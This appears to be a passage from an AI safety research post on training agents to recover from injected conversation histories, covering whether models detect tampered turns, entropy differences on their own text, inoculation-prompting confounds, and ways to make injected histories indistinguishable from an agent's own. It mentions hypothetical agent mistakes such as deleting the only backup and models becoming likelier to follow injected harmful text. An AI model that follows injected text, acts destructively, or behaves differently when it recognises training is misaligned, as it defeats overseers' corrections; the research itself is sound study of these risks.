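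In another experiment, researchers gave 14 models the same conversations, some with one of the assistant's turns replaced. Opus 4.6 did best. If it scored a replaced turn and an original one for signs of tampering, the replaced turn would score higher about 80 percent of the time. When the models were only asked to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement. Africa, Souly and colleagues had also called the ability inconsistent and shallow in an earlier post, *Prefill awareness*.

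Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were the newest models in these experiments, and both now have successors. Newer models may be better at detecting injected text, particularly if they recognize their own style more reliably.

### How models react to their own text

A model can also respond differently to its own text without its output mentioning the difference. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this using *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates probability on a few. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's.

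The difference comes from *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Without post-training, Llama-3.1-70B had nearly the same entropy on all the answers. The effect also depended on model size, and was close to zero at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

In OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, the effect first appeared after training on example answers, and only for text in the assistant's turn. Later stages extended it to other text. A model therefore doesn't need to train on its own outputs to start responding to them differently.

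A prefix on an unexpected topic had a similar effect. When Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama to choose a food and started its answer with "Haggis is", entropy in the rest of the answer was higher than when they asked it about haggis. They didn't test agents, but an agent might likewise continue less predictably from an injected history than from its own, and so change course more easily.

They also asked Llama whether someone had started its answer. They could make it stop reporting an injection by changing its stored representation of the user's request to match the injected topic, even after it had finished its answer. The part of the change related to entropy and surprise had no effect on Llama's report, and the rest reproduced the whole effect. The model's automatic reaction and its explicit report therefore seem to use different mechanisms.

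A training update can use any difference inside the network between injected text and the model's own, even if the model can't report that difference. A model that always claims to have written the text could therefore still learn to behave differently after injected text. Professor forcing's discriminator was trained to detect similar differences in hidden states.

### Does recovery depend on recognition?

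Prediction 6 was that an agent may learn to recover only from histories it can recognise as injected. The experiments so far show that models can often tell injected histories from their own when asked, and that networks can react to the difference without being asked. But they don't show that training would make recovery depend on that difference, and no published experiment seems to have tested this directly.

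The closest evidence comes from research on *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add an instruction during training that asks for an unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction afterwards, to keep the model from learning the behaviour in general. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can make whatever the model learns depend on that prompt, so wanted behaviour can also weaken once the prompt is gone. Rewording the prompt during training reduced the problem.

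If all the injected histories share a style, that style could act like the fixed prompt. But Anthropic reports that irrelevant changes to training prompts had a much smaller effect than an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour. A difference in date format may therefore matter less than an obvious change in the agent's personality. Both studies changed prompts rather than an agent's past actions, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect for injected histories.

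The strong prediction that nothing carries over is clearly wrong, since RECAP and the prefix training by Setlur and colleagues both also helped on prompts without a prefix. Some of the gains may still fail to carry over. For example, RECAP's gains at the lowest share of injected reasoning didn't extend to disguised requests. The model may have depended on the injected text, or it may have had too little practice.

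Researchers could test this directly by training two agents on the same hazards. For the first agent, every injected history would have a distinctive mark, such as an unusual date format, and no ordinary history would have it. For the second, half of the injected histories and half of the ordinary ones would have the mark. The researchers would then remove the mark and measure recovery on new injected histories and on each agent's own failures. If the prediction is right, the first agent should lose much more of its ability to recover.

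Teaching a model to recognise injected text may not solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues trained nine models to say whether they had meant an earlier answer. Most improved on that question, but the training didn't help when the researchers asked about tampering instead. Most of the models also became more likely to follow injected harmful text, although the loss covered only their answers to the later question. The researchers suggest this happens because the same weights produce both the continuation and the later answer. Training can therefore change how a model responds to a prefix even when the loss excludes that prefix.

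### Making injected histories harder to recognise

Cues are a problem only when they appear in injected mistakes but not in the agent's own. If an agent learns to stop whenever its history contains a decision to delete the only backup, for example, the lesson also applies to its own mistakes, since they contain the same decision.

One remedy is to write the injected text in the policy's style. Wang and colleagues gave each model five examples of its own ordinary answers to imitate when writing the injected text. Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34 to 6 percent for injected reasoning, from 35 to 0 percent for answer openings, and from 9 to 0 percent for earlier answers. Sonnet 4.5's rate for injected reasoning fell from 89 to 4 percent.

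This takes few resources, but the texts were short and had no tool calls. Rewriting a long agent history could change a command or remove the mistake, so a developer would have to check each rewrite. Low detection rates also don't prove that the network processes the text as it would its own. A stricter test would be to train a classifier on the network's hidden states and see whether it can still separate injected histories from real ones.

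The policy could also write the history under a temporary instruction. A developer might tell the agent to hurry and skip its usual checks, let it work on a real test machine until it decides to delete the archive, then remove the instruction and start training from there. The commands would match the file states, and the wording would mostly be the agent's own. But Opus 4.5 could detect about a third of the injected reasoning it had written on instruction, so a model may still detect an injected history that it wrote itself.

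Traces of the instruction can remain in the text. An agent told to hurry, for example, may mention the hurry or make mistakes it wouldn't otherwise make. Explicit references are easy to filter out, but a careless attitude throughout the history is harder to remove. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama had higher entropy when it followed one persona while reading text written under another.

Mixing in the agent's own failures avoids this problem, because the current policy produces these histories when it goes wrong. Setlur and colleagues show that correct solutions found by repeated sampling stay fairly close to the model's usual output, and the same calculation applies to failures. If 1 run in 500 contains the mistake, these runs have a KL divergence from ordinary ones of ln 500, or about 6.2, regardless of length. But if each token of another author's text adds 0.1 to the divergence, a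 history of 2,000 tokens reaches 200.

At ten minutes a run, finding one such failure takes about 83 hours of machine time, but the agent can then practise on it many times. Training that uses even a few of these histories often enough would penalise an agent that recovers only when it recognises an injection.

Formatting traces are the easiest to remove, once someone has found them. Developers need to inspect the raw text that reaches the model, since the hidden tags in Wang and colleagues' experiment didn't appear in the viewer. They can also save and reload ordinary runs with the same software as the injected ones, so any leftover marks appear in both. This wouldn't remove differences in content, such as a file date that doesn't match the machine's clock.
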